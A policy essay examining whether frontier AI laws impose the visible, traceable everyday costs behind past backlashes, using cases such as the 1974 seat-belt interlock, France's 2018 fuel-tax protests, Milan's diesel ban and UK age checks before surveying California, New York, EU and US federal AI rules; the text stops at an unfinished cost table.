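# Does frontier AI regulation impose the visible everyday costs that trigger mass backlash?

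## What does it mean for a regulation to have visible everyday costs?

Frontier AI regulation means legal duties on the few companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. These models can do many kinds of work, such as writing, programming and answering questions, and most people encounter them through chatbots. The term excludes rules for those who use AI, such as a law on how employers may screen job applicants with software. The duties now in force mostly concern disclosure and safety, but some campaigners and legislators want far more, up to a pause in development or a ban on the most advanced systems.

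Some regulations anger millions of people, while others cost a few firms a great deal and almost nobody else notices. Suppose a government raises the fuel tax by ten cents a litre. A driver who buys 40 litres a week pays four dollars more each week, sees the new price on roadside signs, and knows or soon learns who raised it. Taxes like this have led to large street protests. Suppose the government also orders five AI companies to publish safety plans explaining how they will manage the dangers of their models. Lawyers and engineers at the companies spend some months on the plans, but a person who uses one of the companies' chatbots to draft letters notices no change.

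Whether a regulation's costs trigger backlash depends on who pays, whether they notice, and whom they blame, rather than on the total. A small fuel tax that cost 50 million drivers $10 a year each would total $500 million a year, the same as a safety duty that cost five companies $100 million a year each.

### Who organises

The political scientist James Q. Wilson gave the standard account of how the distribution of costs shapes politics. He sketched it in the last chapter of *Political Organizations* (1973). According to the website Contemporary Thinkers, he developed it more fully in the conclusion to *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), after sending students to study how regulatory agencies worked.

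Wilson was answering Theodore Lowi, who held that a policy's type determines the politics around it and sorted policies by how government coerces people. Wilson accepted the basic idea but thought Lowi's categories overlapped. Greenberg, Miller and colleagues (1977), in *Developing Public Policy Theory*, repeat one of Wilson's examples: a bill against discrimination in hotels and restaurants regulates businesses but also redistributes access to them from one social group to another, so it could be classed as either regulatory or redistributive.

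Wilson proposed asking whether a policy's costs fall heavily on a small group or thinly on a large one, and whether its benefits do. *Types of Policy and Types of Politics* (Gustavsson, 1980) quotes his qualification that this should be judged "from the point of view of those who bear the costs". Costs therefore count as the people who bear them perceive them, even if an economist would calculate them differently. The answers to the two questions combine to give four kinds of politics, and *Models of Regulation* (DeLong, 1982), a review of the 1980 book, lists Wilson's names for them.

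| | Concentrated benefits | Diffuse benefits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Concentrated costs | Interest group politics (workplace safety rules, with unions against employers) | Entrepreneurial politics (American car safety laws of the 1960s) |
| Diffuse costs | Client politics (price supports for sugar growers) | Majoritarian politics (the creation of Social Security, the US public pension, in 1935) |

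The car safety laws come from Wilson's own discussion of Lowi. The other examples come from Cameron's *Assessing the Lay of the Land*, a Princeton teaching chapter that describes Social Security as only an approximate fit.

The table helps predict who will organise, because people tend to hire lawyers and fund associations only when they have a lot at stake. Sugar is the textbook case of client politics. Each American shopper pays slightly more for it, while a handful of growers collect large sums. Cameron notes that the shoppers do not even perceive this. Wilson expected the winners in such cases to keep the policy out of sight so that the payers would not form a group of their own.

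When costs are concentrated and benefits are diffuse, the regulated firms organise at once. A law then passes only if a legislator or campaigner, the "entrepreneur" in the name, takes up the cause of the scattered beneficiaries. By Gustavsson's account, Wilson expected these campaigners to be moralistic, to single out an evil, preferably one with a corporate name, and to resist compromise because it would weaken their appeal. A duty on five AI companies to publish safety plans looks like this kind of policy. The firms know what compliance will cost them, while the benefit, a somewhat lower chance of a disaster, is spread across the whole public.

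The table is much less useful for predicting how angry the public will become. A sugar price support and a fuel tax both impose a diffuse cost. By Wilson's logic, the people who pay should stay quiet in both cases, because none of them has enough at stake to justify the trouble of organising. Yet drivers sometimes protest against fuel taxes, while shoppers stay quiet about sugar.

Cameron describes an American case of backlash from the people who had to pay for a policy. In 1988 Congress added cover for catastrophic illness to Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older people, and raised the premiums of better-off members to pay for it. Officials and the main pensioners' association considered this a sensible fix. At first the organised opposition came mainly from one pressure group, but after the act passed, the opposition grew into what Cameron calls a "firestorm", and Congress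 repealed the act.

### Who gets the blame

*Traceability and Mass Policy Feedback Effects* (Hamel 2024) summarizes R. Douglas Arnold's argument in *The Logic of Congressional Action* (1990) that a policy must meet two conditions before it changes how people vote. First, people must be able to see its effect in their daily lives. Arnold's examples are ten per cent inflation, a lost job, a new tax and a cancelled student loan, whereas even someone who buys bread often would not notice a price cut of a few cents. Second, people must be able to trace the effect to government, which means seeing that government caused it and that a particular politician or party is responsible. When both parties back a policy, a voter who hates it cannot punish one by voting for the other.

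The longer the chain of causes between a regulation and a cost, the harder the cost is to trace. For a fuel tax, the chain is very short. But suppose a safety law raises an AI company's costs, its managers decide some months later to charge a dollar more for a subscription, and computer chip prices rise in the same quarter. A subscriber would struggle to trace the increase to the law.

Hamel tested the idea on two Roosevelt administration job programmes of the 1930s, which both built roads and schools and together spent $12 billion. The Works Progress Administration hired people directly and paid them with government cheques. The Public Works Administration paid private contractors, who did the hiring, so many workers had no way of knowing that their wages came from Washington. Hamel compared counties that received different amounts from each programme. Going from the 10th to the 90th percentile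 of counties by Works Progress spending raised the Democratic share of the presidential vote by about 1.46 percentage points. Public Works spending had no discernible effect.

This is good evidence that traceability matters, though it concerns gratitude for benefits rather than anger at costs, and the effect is small. On the other side, Hamel himself cites research in which governors gained votes after enacting a tax credit for low earners, who often do not realise that the benefit comes from government. A preprint, *The effect of policy traceability on legislative incentives*, also reports two survey experiments in which political elites cared whether voters could trace a policy's effects, while prospective voters were indifferent. The survey result counts less against traceability than it seems to, because traceability is supposed to work by hiding or revealing a link that voters must otherwise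 work out for themselves, and respondents who read a description of a policy already know that the policy exists. But it does suggest that people do not object to untraceable costs as such and just fail to connect them with anyone.

Elites care, as one would expect from Weaver's *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* (1986). He argues that politicians want to avoid blame for unpopular acts more than they want credit for popular ones, because voters are more sensitive to real or potential losses than to gains. So politicians keep awkward questions off the agenda, find scapegoats, pass the decision to somebody else, or adopt a position once it becomes popular. *Policy Leadership and the Blame Trap* (Weaver, 2013) adds the automatic trigger, a formula written into law today that cuts a benefit years later, when the politicians who passed it are no longer exposed to blame. Even automatic cuts may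 not hold, as Swedish and German politicians softened such cuts to pensions when elections approached.

Legislators who fear a backlash try to avoid blame by writing laws that place the costs on firms, delay them, or hide them. Existing laws are therefore disproportionately ones that somebody expected the public to tolerate, which makes the historical record harder to interpret. If nobody protests against a mild AI law, that is only weak evidence of how the public would react to a severe one.

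### Why losing something is worse than never getting it

Weaver's voters feel losses more than gains, a tendency psychologists call loss aversion. Researchers measure it with a coefficient, where 2 means that losing a dollar hurts twice as much as gaining a dollar pleases. Brown, Imai and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion*, pooled 607 estimates from 150 articles and found a mean of 1.955, with a 95 per cent probability that the true value lies between 1.820 and 2.102. Healthcare Economist's *Kahneman and Tversky's Prospect Theory posit that individuals have loss aversion* (2024) compares that result with Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's well-known 1992 estimate of 2.25. It also cites two earlier meta-analyses with lower estimates, one of 1.31 for financial lotteries and one of 1.49 or 1.73, depending on the model, for consumers' choices between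 brands.

A rule that costs a household $5 a month and brings it a monthly benefit worth $8 leaves it $3 a month better off. Whether the household feels better off depends on how much more heavily it weighs losses than gains.

| Loss aversion coefficient | What the $5 loss feels like | Net feeling after the $8 gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (no loss aversion) | $5.00 | +$3.00 |
| 1.31 | $6.55 | +$1.45 |
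| 1.955 | $9.78 | −$1.78 |
| 2.25 | $11.25 | −$3.25 |

The break-even point is 1.6, and of the two estimates for brand choice, one is above it and the other below. So loss aversion can make a worthwhile rule unpopular, but it may not always do so. The example also favors the rule by assuming that the household notices the whole benefit, even though few people notice when a disaster has been prevented.

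Whether people already have a benefit matters as much as the loss-aversion coefficient. Suppose an AI feature is worth $5 a month to a user. If a regulator makes the company withdraw it, the user feels a loss of about $9.78 a month at the mean estimate. If the rule stops the company from ever launching it, the user misses a gain of $5 a month and may not know about it. *Loss Aversion in Politics* (Alesina and Passarelli, 2019) models voters who make the same distinction, and their loss aversion produces a bias towards existing policy.

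In *The case against loss aversion*, Collins relays David Gal and Derek Rucker's argument that people have no general bias towards avoiding losses over pursuing gains, and that the relative weight of the two depends on context. They may be right, but the argument about regulation can still hold if people tend to resent a government taking away something they use. If that isn't true of AI products, a backlash would be harder to provoke than loss aversion implies.

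### Five tests

All this suggests five tests of whether a rule imposes the kind of cost that could set off a mass backlash.

1. The cost reaches many people at once. For Wilson, a wide spread is the reason payers stay quiet, but it is also what makes a crowd possible. Gustavsson adds a useful refinement: a group can be large and still be easy to pick out. Drivers and pensioners are like this, and they find each other more easily than "consumers" do.
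2. People feel it. This is Arnold's visibility, and it is where sugar drops out.
3. It takes away something they already have, whether money, convenience or a product they are used to.
4. They can trace it to government, and preferably to a politician they can vote against.
5. It is hard to avoid. Someone who can switch to a near-perfect substitute loses only the trouble of switching. A commuter with no bus has to buy the fuel.

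The fuel tax meets all five conditions. The safety plan fails the first, because its cost falls on five companies. The Medicare premiums of 1988 largely meet the first four, because they took money from a large, recognisable group under an act that its members could name.

These tests are a matter of degree, and nobody has measured how much weight each deserves. They probably do not add up, since sugar prices reach nearly everyone and are hard to escape, yet that doesn't matter if shoppers never notice them. The tests also work better on single provisions than on whole laws. Greenberg and colleagues describe a Chicago Transit Authority request for a state subsidy that might have passed as an ordinary handout, but a dispute over who would pay for it defeated the proposal. An AI law could likewise contain both a filing duty that no user would notice and a power to pull a popular product off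 the market.

### What counts as mass backlash

Mass backlash here means broad opposition by ordinary people, either organised or expressed in elections. Examples include large protests, petitions with a great many real signatures, and elections in which politicians lose their seats because they supported a law.

Lobbying by the regulated industry does not count as mass backlash, however fierce it is. Wilson's scheme predicts such lobbying for any rule that puts its costs on a few firms, so it is not evidence of how the public feels. Companies also differ from mass movements in having a lot of money but few votes. Cameron points out that Apple had a net income of $39.5 billion in 2014 and fewer than 100,000 employees. But some groups are harder to classify, such as the National Rifle Association, which he describes as a mass membership of gun owners and, in effect, a trade association for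 gun makers. In such cases, one has to ask whether the members would mobilize without the manufacturers.

Weak support for a rule in a poll does not count as backlash either. Someone who tells an interviewer that she opposes a rule may never think about it again. Even widely held opinions can fail to change policy. By Cameron's figures, about 80 per cent of both Democrats and Republicans favour stronger background checks on people who buy guns at gun shows, but Congress has repeatedly voted the idea down. If a majority that large can fail to get a law passed, a lukewarm majority against a law may well fail to get it repealed. Polls are still useful because a backlash has to draw on people who dislike the rule, but they don't show whether those people will act.

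### Can a campaign redescribe the costs?

The main objection to all this is that an analyst cannot simply count costs and benefits, because whoever campaigns on a law will try to redescribe them. Greenberg and colleagues made this point against Lowi, using the original fight over Medicare. The proposal would tax workers to pay for the care of the elderly. The American Medical Association, which represents doctors, recast it as government control of medicine, and persuaded some people but not others. To classify the policy, an analyst must decide "whose perceptions" to use, and there is no objective way to do so. The same objection applies to Wilson, who defined costs from the payers' point of view. Cameron drops Wilson's distinction between concentrated and diffuse costs for a related reason. He calls the way costs fall "highly malleable", a product of the political fight and not a cause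 of it, and sorts policies by which side is organised.

The baseline is open to dispute too. Gustavsson discusses a Swedish argument over whether the marginal tax rate in one income bracket should be 65 or 60 per cent. Compared with having no income tax, either rate takes from the few and gives to the many, but the politicians saw the lower rate as a favour to a few people at everyone else's expense. Loss aversion depends entirely on the baseline, so a campaign that shifts the baseline can turn a forgone gain into a loss. An advertisement could easily claim, for example, that regulators are "taking away" an AI model that no customer has ever used.

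This objection seriously weakens two of the five tests, because a skilful campaigner can change whether people think they have lost something and whether they blame the government for it. The other three are harder to influence because they are matters of fact: whether the subscription price went up, whether the product is still available, and whether there is a good substitute. A campaigner can blame a law for a price rise that has some other cause, but will have a harder time persuading people that they are paying more when their bill is the same.

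Weaver, however, wrote that voters are sensitive to potential losses as well as real ones, so they may object to a rule that has not yet cost them anything. His later essay recalls the claim by prominent Republicans that Barack Obama's health law would create "death panels" to cut off funding for the elderly and critically ill. The claim was useful even though no such panel existed. Such fears are easiest to raise when nobody can yet say what a rule will cost. DeLong, following the legal scholar Peter Schuck, calls this situation common and says Wilson's typology does not cover it. A pause in AI development would be easier to fear than a duty to publish a document, because the costs of a pause would depend on how long it lasted and on what the companies would otherwise have built.

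## Which regulations have provoked mass backlash, and which have not?

In the early 1970s the American road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, preferred equipment that protected people in crashes without their having to do anything, chiefly air bags. When air bags were delayed, it required a device that made people wear their seat belts. Drivers hated the device, and Congress ended the requirement in 1974. Air bags are now in every new car, and hardly anyone objects to them.

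### The interlock and the air bag

The regulator required an ignition interlock on every 1974 model car. According to the Transportation Research Board's *Buckling Up* (2004), the engine would start only if the driver sat down first and then pulled out or fastened the seat belt. The order mattered because drivers had learned to silence the buzzers on earlier cars by leaving the belt buckled behind them or tying a knot in it. Even a driver who only wanted to let the engine idle had to follow this sequence.

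The seat-belt interlock raised belt use at first. A count in 19 cities found about 67 per cent of drivers in 1974 cars wearing belts, against 28 per cent in 1973 cars, which had only a buzzer and a light. But the gain shrank as owners disconnected the device. Marist Poll puts belt use among Americans at the time at 11 to 14 per cent, so most buyers of 1974 cars had to change what they did every time they got in.

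The House of Representatives voted 339 to 49 to end the seat-belt interlock requirement, a vote TIME's *A No to Belts and Bags* attributes to "the volume and vehemence of constituent mail". The resulting law also prohibited the continuous buzzer, and that prohibition was still in force thirty years later. According to Jalopnik's *There Was Once A Time When Consumers Fought*, the law let owners disable the interlocks they already had and gave Congress 60 days to veto any future air bag rule. The regulator fell back on a light and chime lasting four to eight seconds, which had almost no effect on belt use. In a test with rental cars at Phoenix airport, 13.1 per cent of drivers with the new reminder buckled up, compared with 12.8 per cent with no reminder.

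The public accepted air bags much more readily. In a 1978 survey cited by the Transportation Research Board, Americans preferred automatic crash protection to rules that force behaviour by two to one. The government ordered carmakers to phase in automatic protection from the 1987 models. Manufacturers first tried motorised belts, which were cumbersome, and then settled on air bags. An air bag almost certainly costs a buyer more than an interlock did, but the buyer pays once, in the price of the car, as with stronger doors and better brakes, and then never has to think about it.

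The comparison is imperfect because attitudes changed between 1974 and 1990. By 1992, 93 per cent of Americans lived under state laws that required them to wear seat belts, and no backlash on the scale of 1974 stopped those laws. So people will sometimes tolerate rules that force them to change their behaviour. The laws probably met less resistance because most were easy to ignore. Even in 2002, police in 32 states could ticket an unbelted driver only after stopping the car for another reason.

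### Fuel in France

The French fuel tax protests of 2018 are the best-known recent revolt against a regulatory cost. The government planned to raise the diesel tax by about 6.5 cents a litre in January 2019, which would have cost a driver who buys 40 litres a week about €2.60 more each week. Fuel prices were already rising. On 17 November 2018 more than 280,000 people, by the interior ministry's count, joined blockades and demonstrations, many wearing the yellow safety vests that French drivers have to carry. They organised themselves, without the kind of company campaign that Uber and TikTok have used to mobilise their users.

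The yellow vest protesters argued that the tax fell hardest on working-class households, and the government abandoned the increase as the protests spread. *The Political Consequences of Green Policies* (Colantone, Di Lonardo and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey in which yellow vest activists expressed concern about ecology and supported various green policies, but wanted the costs shared more fairly.

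### Diesel cars in Milan

It is hard to tell from protests what effect the tax had, because nobody knows how the same people would have behaved without it. Colantone and colleagues found a case in Milan that allowed a proper comparison. In July 2018 the city's centre-left mayor, Giuseppe Sala, announced Area B, a zone covering 72 per cent of the city and home to 97 per cent of its residents. The city would ban the most polluting cars from the zone on weekdays between 7.30 and 19.30. The ban affected 118,259 vehicles, about 17 per cent of those registered in Milan. Lega, a populist right-wing party, led the opposition and collected signatures to abolish the zone.

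In January 2021 the researchers surveyed 1,073 Milanese car owners, including 293 who owned diesel cars in the Euro 4 emissions class, which the city had banned. Most of these diesel owners reported losing money, with a median loss of €3,750, or about 17 per cent of a typical resident's gross annual income.

The study compared these owners with 412 owners of similar cars that the city had not banned, namely Euro 4 petrol cars and newer Euro 5 petrol and diesel cars. A comparison with everyone else would mislead, since people who buy diesels tend to drive more and may vote differently regardless of the ban.

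1. Take the difference in Lega voting between diesel and petrol owners in Euro 4, where the city banned only the diesels.
2. Subtract the same difference in Euro 5, where it banned neither.

If diesel owners liked Lega more regardless of the ban, that preference would show up in both classes and cancel out. The remaining difference is the effect of the ban, provided that the gap between diesel and petrol owners would have been the same in each class without it.

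In the European Parliament election of May 2019, owning a banned car raised the chance of voting for Lega by 13.5 percentage points, when 24.4 per cent of the sample voted for the party. The 13.5-point figure is the average of six estimates, which range from 9.4 to 18.3 points. Two of the six are not statistically significant at the usual threshold, and even the highest has a margin of error from about 3 to 34 points. The evidence that owning a banned car increased support for Lega is therefore fairly secure, but the size of the increase is uncertain.

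Two checks support the finding. The researchers compared owners of Euro 5 diesels, which the city had not banned, with owners of still newer cars and found no shift towards Lega. Owners of Euro 4 diesels had also not been drifting towards Lega in earlier elections.

The ban did not apply to Euro 4 diesels until October 2019, five months after the vote. Some owners may already have seen their car's resale value fall, but they could all still drive into the city. They reacted to a loss they expected, which supports Weaver's claim that voters respond to potential losses as well as real ones.

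Like the yellow vests, these owners had not turned against environmentalism. They were as likely as other owners to support cutting emissions, and somewhat more likely to express interest in giving money to a local clean-air group. But their view of who should pay did change. They were 36 points more likely to agree that protecting the environment is a job for governments and big firms more than for citizens. People with that view would presumably prefer a rule that a few large companies pay for.

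The reaction in Milan is better described as a sharp response from the minority who paid for the ban than as a mass backlash. There were demonstrations and lawsuits, and the ban remained an issue in local politics. Yet if the owner of every banned vehicle had reacted as the Euro 4 owners did, Lega would have gained only about 16,000 votes. About half of the voters who switched to Lega came from small parties, and the mayor's Democratic Party did not measurably lose support among the affected owners. The study was not designed to estimate the effect on the whole city, where the Democrats may even have gained from residents who liked the ban. Milan kept Area B, and Sala won re-election in the first round in 2021.

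Colantone and colleagues also mention a similar pattern in Canada. Leah Stokes found that Ontario's governing party lost between 4 and 10 per cent of the vote in precincts with an existing or planned wind turbine.

### Does compensation work?

Milan offered owners of banned cars money towards a replacement car, a bicycle or a public transport pass. The average payment was €2,328 in 2019 and €3,557 in 2020, close to the median loss. When compensated and uncompensated owners are separated in the analysis, uncompensated owners were 20.7 points more likely to vote for Lega. Compensation was associated with a drop of 25.4 points, enough to offset the entire increase.

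The evidence that compensation prevents backlash is weaker than it looks. The survey recorded whether owners had received money by January 2021, but the election was in May 2019. At the time of the vote, applications had been open for only a few weeks, and only to people with an adjusted household income below €25,000, or €28,000 for those aged 65 and over. The city had not yet announced that it would open the scheme to everybody. Only about 12 per cent of the Euro 4 diesel owners in the sample reported an income below €30,000. Most of those who received money therefore probably got it in 2020, too late to influence their vote unless they had already been expecting it.

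Owners also had to apply for the payments, and those who applied may have trusted the city more to begin with. Colantone and colleagues acknowledge both problems and do not claim to have shown that the payments caused the difference in Milan. It is still plausible that compensating people makes them less angry.

### Age checks in Britain

The closest digital precedent is the British Online Safety Act. Since 25 July 2025 it has required websites with pornography, and many with other material harmful to children, to check that users are adults, for instance with a face scan, photo ID or a credit card. Like rules for AI developers, the Act places the duty on companies, but its checks appeared on users' own screens.

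The *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026) by Ofcom, the British communications regulator, counts 69 million age checks on 32 services in the second half of 2025, 23 times as many as in the previous six months. Daily visits to adult sites fell by roughly a third. The true fall was probably smaller, because many people turned to virtual private networks (VPNs), which make a user appear to be in another country. The number of people in Britain using a VPN on a typical day rose from about 1.2 million before the checks to about 2.2 million afterwards. Ofcom's earlier data, from another supplier, had shown VPN use dropping back after an initial rise, but the newer figures show that it stayed high.

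A petition to repeal the UK's Online Safety Act passed 400,000 signatures within days and later 550,000, according to EFF, an American digital rights group that opposes the act. That is about one for every hundred British adults. The government replied that it had no plans to repeal the law, as TechRadar's *'No plans to repeal the Online Safety Act'* reported.

Polls showed much more support for the checks than the petition might suggest. YouGov (2025) polled 7,504 adults the day before the checks began and found 80 per cent in favour. A week later, support was 69 per cent. Smith (2025) notes in *How have Britons reacted to age verification?* that the second poll asked about a broader set of websites, so the wording may explain part of the fall. Eight months on, YouGov found 75 per cent support.

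Among the 34 per cent who had come across a check, 63 per cent still supported the rule. Given the overall figure, support among everyone else must have been about 81 per cent. Coming across a check may have put some people off, but those who had done so were also disproportionately young men, the group that liked the rule least. Among men born since the late 1990s, 46 per cent were in favour and 43 per cent were against.

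An Ipsos survey helps explain how the Online Safety Act's age checks can be both popular and widely dodged. In *Britons back Online Safety Act’s age checks, but are sceptical of effectiveness*, 69 per cent supported the checks, but only 14 per cent said they would submit proof of age to a pornography site. Many people evidently support a check they don't intend to go through themselves. Anyone who objects can avoid it by using a VPN, finding a site that ignores the law, or doing without pornography.

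The law survived, and in June 2026 the government went further. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Social media to be banned for under-16s in landmark government move* (2026) announced that social media platforms would have to shut out under-16s, with the change expected in spring 2027. Enforcing the ban might have meant restricting VPNs as well. About two in three people support such a ban, but Ipsos' *2 in 3 support social media ban for under-16s* found that support fell to 48 per cent if the law also banned VPNs outright, and to about half if everyone had to upload an ID or credit card. In July 2026 the government dropped its plan to restrict VPNs, so adults can still use them to get around age checks. *The UK drops its VPN restrictions plan* (Stan, 2026) attributes the decision to the government's own research, which found that children use VPNs for privacy and not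 to dodge age checks.

### Costs that nobody marched against

Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments phased out chlorofluorocarbons, the ozone-destroying gases then common in refrigerators, air conditioners and spray cans. This changed products in nearly every home in the rich world. But the rules applied to chemical companies and manufacturers, and people could keep the refrigerators they had. Replacements used a different gas but kept food just as cold, and their price tags didn't show what the change had cost. American owners of older cars did notice, because the coolant for their air conditioning became so expensive in the 1990s that smugglers brought it into the country. But they paid only when the system needed refilling, and they never formed a movement.

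Cookie banners are a harder case because everyone sees them. A 2009 change to European Union law requires websites to get consent before storing most cookies, the small files that let a site recognise a visitor, and websites responded with pop-ups. Someone who closes five banners a day, at three seconds each, would spend about an hour and a half a year on them. Across Europe, this adds up to an enormous waste of time, and almost everybody complains about it, but it has not led to mass protests. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed reducing the number of banners as part of a general plan to simplify its digital rules.

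Part of the reason must be that each loss is so small. It is also unclear whom to blame. The law requires consent, but each company designs its own banner, often making "accept" the easiest button to find, so a visitor may well blame the website. Someone who blames the law would struggle to name a politician to vote against, because many governments and the European Parliament negotiated it.

### Which tests separate the two groups?

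A rough rating of each rule on the five tests looks like this.

| Rule | Reaches many at once | People feel it | Takes away something they have | Traceable to government | Hard to avoid | What followed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seat-belt interlock | Mostly (buyers of new cars) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Congress banned it |
| French fuel tax rise | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Government dropped it |
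| Milan's Area B | Partly (17% of vehicles) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Affected owners moved to Lega; ban stayed |
| British age checks | Partly (a third of adults) | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | Large petition; law stayed and grew |
| Air bags | Yes | Barely | No | Barely | Yes | No revolt |
| Ozone phase-out | Yes | Barely | Barely | Barely | No | No revolt |
| Cookie banners | Yes | Yes | Barely | Partly | Partly | Complaints |

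The number of people a regulation affects does not distinguish the regulations that provoked mass backlash from those that did not. Air bags, refrigerators and cookie banners affect nearly everybody, while the Milan ban affected a minority. The number affected seems to determine how big a backlash can get once people are angry, but to have little to do with whether they get angry.

People seem to revolt only against rules whose cost they feel, since none of the rules they barely felt led to a revolt. But feeling the cost is not enough, because people felt the cost of cookie banners and did not revolt. The third and fourth tests explain most of the difference. In every revolt, people lost something they already had and knew which government had taken it.

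The fifth test seems to affect how far a backlash goes. British internet users had a clear grievance and knew whom to blame, but they could also easily download a VPN. Many people signed the petition, but far more got around the checks or accepted them. The interlock doesn't fit this pattern neatly, because many owners disconnected it and Congress still got the letters. Perhaps having to tamper with a new car to make it start was itself irritating.

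The size of the loss and whether people accept the regulation's purpose also seem to matter, though the five tests leave them out. Losing €3,750 is different in kind from losing three seconds. The interlock protected drivers from their own choices, which many resented, whereas age checks are meant to protect children, and most Britons supported them even though under a third thought they would work.

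### Why famous cases mislead

This section draws on seven rules, at least three of which were chosen because they provoked backlash, so it makes backlash look far more common than it is. American federal agencies alone issue roughly 3,000 final rules a year, or about 150,000 over fifty years. Even if 50 of those had provoked a revolt on the scale of the one against the interlock, the rate would be one in 3,000. Most of the other rules cover subjects such as fishing quotas and aircraft parts, and few people outside the affected industries have heard of them.

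Rules that pass all five tests are at risk of a revolt, but even among them revolts may well be the exception, and the famous cases probably make them look more common than they are. France introduced the carbon component of its fuel tax in 2014 and raised it every year from 2015 to 2018. Those increases reached the same drivers at the same pumps and were just as easy to trace, but they produced nothing like the yellow vests. Other factors must have contributed to the revolt in the autumn of 2018, probably including high oil prices and a president whom many people already disliked.

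Politicians also tend to avoid rules they expect to enrage people, which biases the record in the other direction. For instance, we can't know how Britons would have reacted to losing their VPNs.

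## Who pays for today's frontier AI laws, and would users pay more?

Nearly everything governments now require of frontier AI developers is documentation, reporting, or model testing. Two American states and the European Union have passed such laws. The US federal government has mostly relied on voluntary agreements with companies, but it has also taken the few steps that users would almost certainly notice.

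### What do the laws require?

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53, 2025) applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. One Nvidia H100 chip, doing perhaps 400 trillion useful operations a second, would need about 70 million hours to do that many, which would cost roughly $140 million at a rental price of $2 an hour. The heaviest duties fall only on developers that also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before.

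These large developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. SB 53 defines this as the risk that a model contributes to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes $1 billion of property damage. A model could do this by helping someone make a biological weapon, for example. Large developers must also send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months. Every frontier developer, large or small, must publish a report with each new model and tell the state about a critical safety incident within 15 days. If the incident threatens imminent death or serious injury, the developer must alert the authorities within 24 hours.

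A user could find the report by looking for it. It lists the model's release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions, and the developer must also give the public a way to contact it. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), a law firm, notes that the EU's comparable disclosures go directly to regulators, so European users would see less.

Under SB 53, California can fine a large developer for breaking its own framework, though it can't block a model. If a company's framework promises not to release a model until it has filters against bioweapons questions, the state can now enforce that promise. Users may then wait longer for the model or have a filter sometimes refuse their harmless questions. But the company can change the promise if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

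New York's RAISE Act is similar, mostly by design. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and signed amendments in March 2026 that brought it closer to California's law. Developers must report safety incidents within 72 hours. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will write detailed rules. Large developers will pay assessments to fund the oversight, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Only the attorney general, not individual users, can sue under the act.

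The EU AI Act of 2024 goes further. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must then test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, reduce the risks it finds, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine a developer that refuses. Users would be most likely to notice this power, out of all the provisions in these three laws, if the Commission ever used it on a popular chatbot.

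| Rule | Who has the heaviest duties | Maximum fine | In force | What a user could notice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 53 | Developers above 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue | $1 million per violation | January 2026 | A public report with each new model |
| New York's RAISE Act | Frontier developers above $500 million in revenue | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | January 2027 | Similar public documents |
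| EU AI Act | Developers of models presumed to pose systemic risk (above 10^25 operations) | 3% of worldwide turnover, or €15 million if higher | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | A restricted or withdrawn model, if the Commission demanded it |

*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026) confirms the New York date, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* is the source for the New York fines.

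### What has the federal government done?

Congress has not passed a frontier AI law. In December 2025, President Trump told federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

In June 2026 Trump moved slightly towards oversight. His executive order, *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), directed agencies to design a voluntary scheme in which developers give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. The scheme covers models with advanced hacking abilities, which officials measure with a classified test. The order rules out any mandatory licence or approval. Koonin (2026) says in *Regulating AI Development* that Trump had withdrawn a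 more ambitious draft because he didn't want to get in the way of American leadership in AI.

Officials finished the scheme in August but still had not published it a month later, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

Two federal actions that same June were much more visible. The Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic take its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models offline. Then OpenAI, at the government's request, launched GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, whom officials approved one by one. Gao (2026) describes both cases in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The report also cites Georgetown University analyst Jessica Ji, who considers the scheme voluntary in name only because a company cannot really refuse once the White House decides that its model threatens national security.

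Officials brought about the most noticeable restrictions on AI products in 2026 without using a frontier AI law. They used an existing export-control power, and in OpenAI's case they simply made a request. An estimate of the burden of AI regulation based only on the statutes would miss these restrictions.

The voluntary accord that Trump and the heads of six companies signed on 29 September 2026 doesn't change what users see on the screen. Each company agreed to strengthen its internal controls, hire an independent auditor and have a committee of its board review the results (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Trump called the accord "morally binding". The companies have until 31 December to hire their auditors, with further deadlines in January (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor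 model safety’*).

A stricter federal law is possible. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September draft that would make AI companies legally responsible for taking reasonable care, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws.

### What does compliance cost?

Reliable published figures for what these laws cost a frontier developer are hard to find, even from people who think they cost too much. In *The high price of regulating AI*, a Washington Examiner opinion piece, the economist and AI entrepreneur Sebastien Laye argues that sweeping AI laws push costs onto entrepreneurs and consumers, but he gives no dollar figure. His main examples are rules on how people use AI, such as Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination and state limits on AI therapy. For the few companies that train the largest models, he would require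 public safety protocols, prompt incident reports and whistleblower protections, which is very close to what SB 53 requires.

Counting the people and contracts a developer would need gives a rough figure. The numbers below are guesses for one large company and are meant to be high.

| Item | Yearly cost |
| --- | --- |
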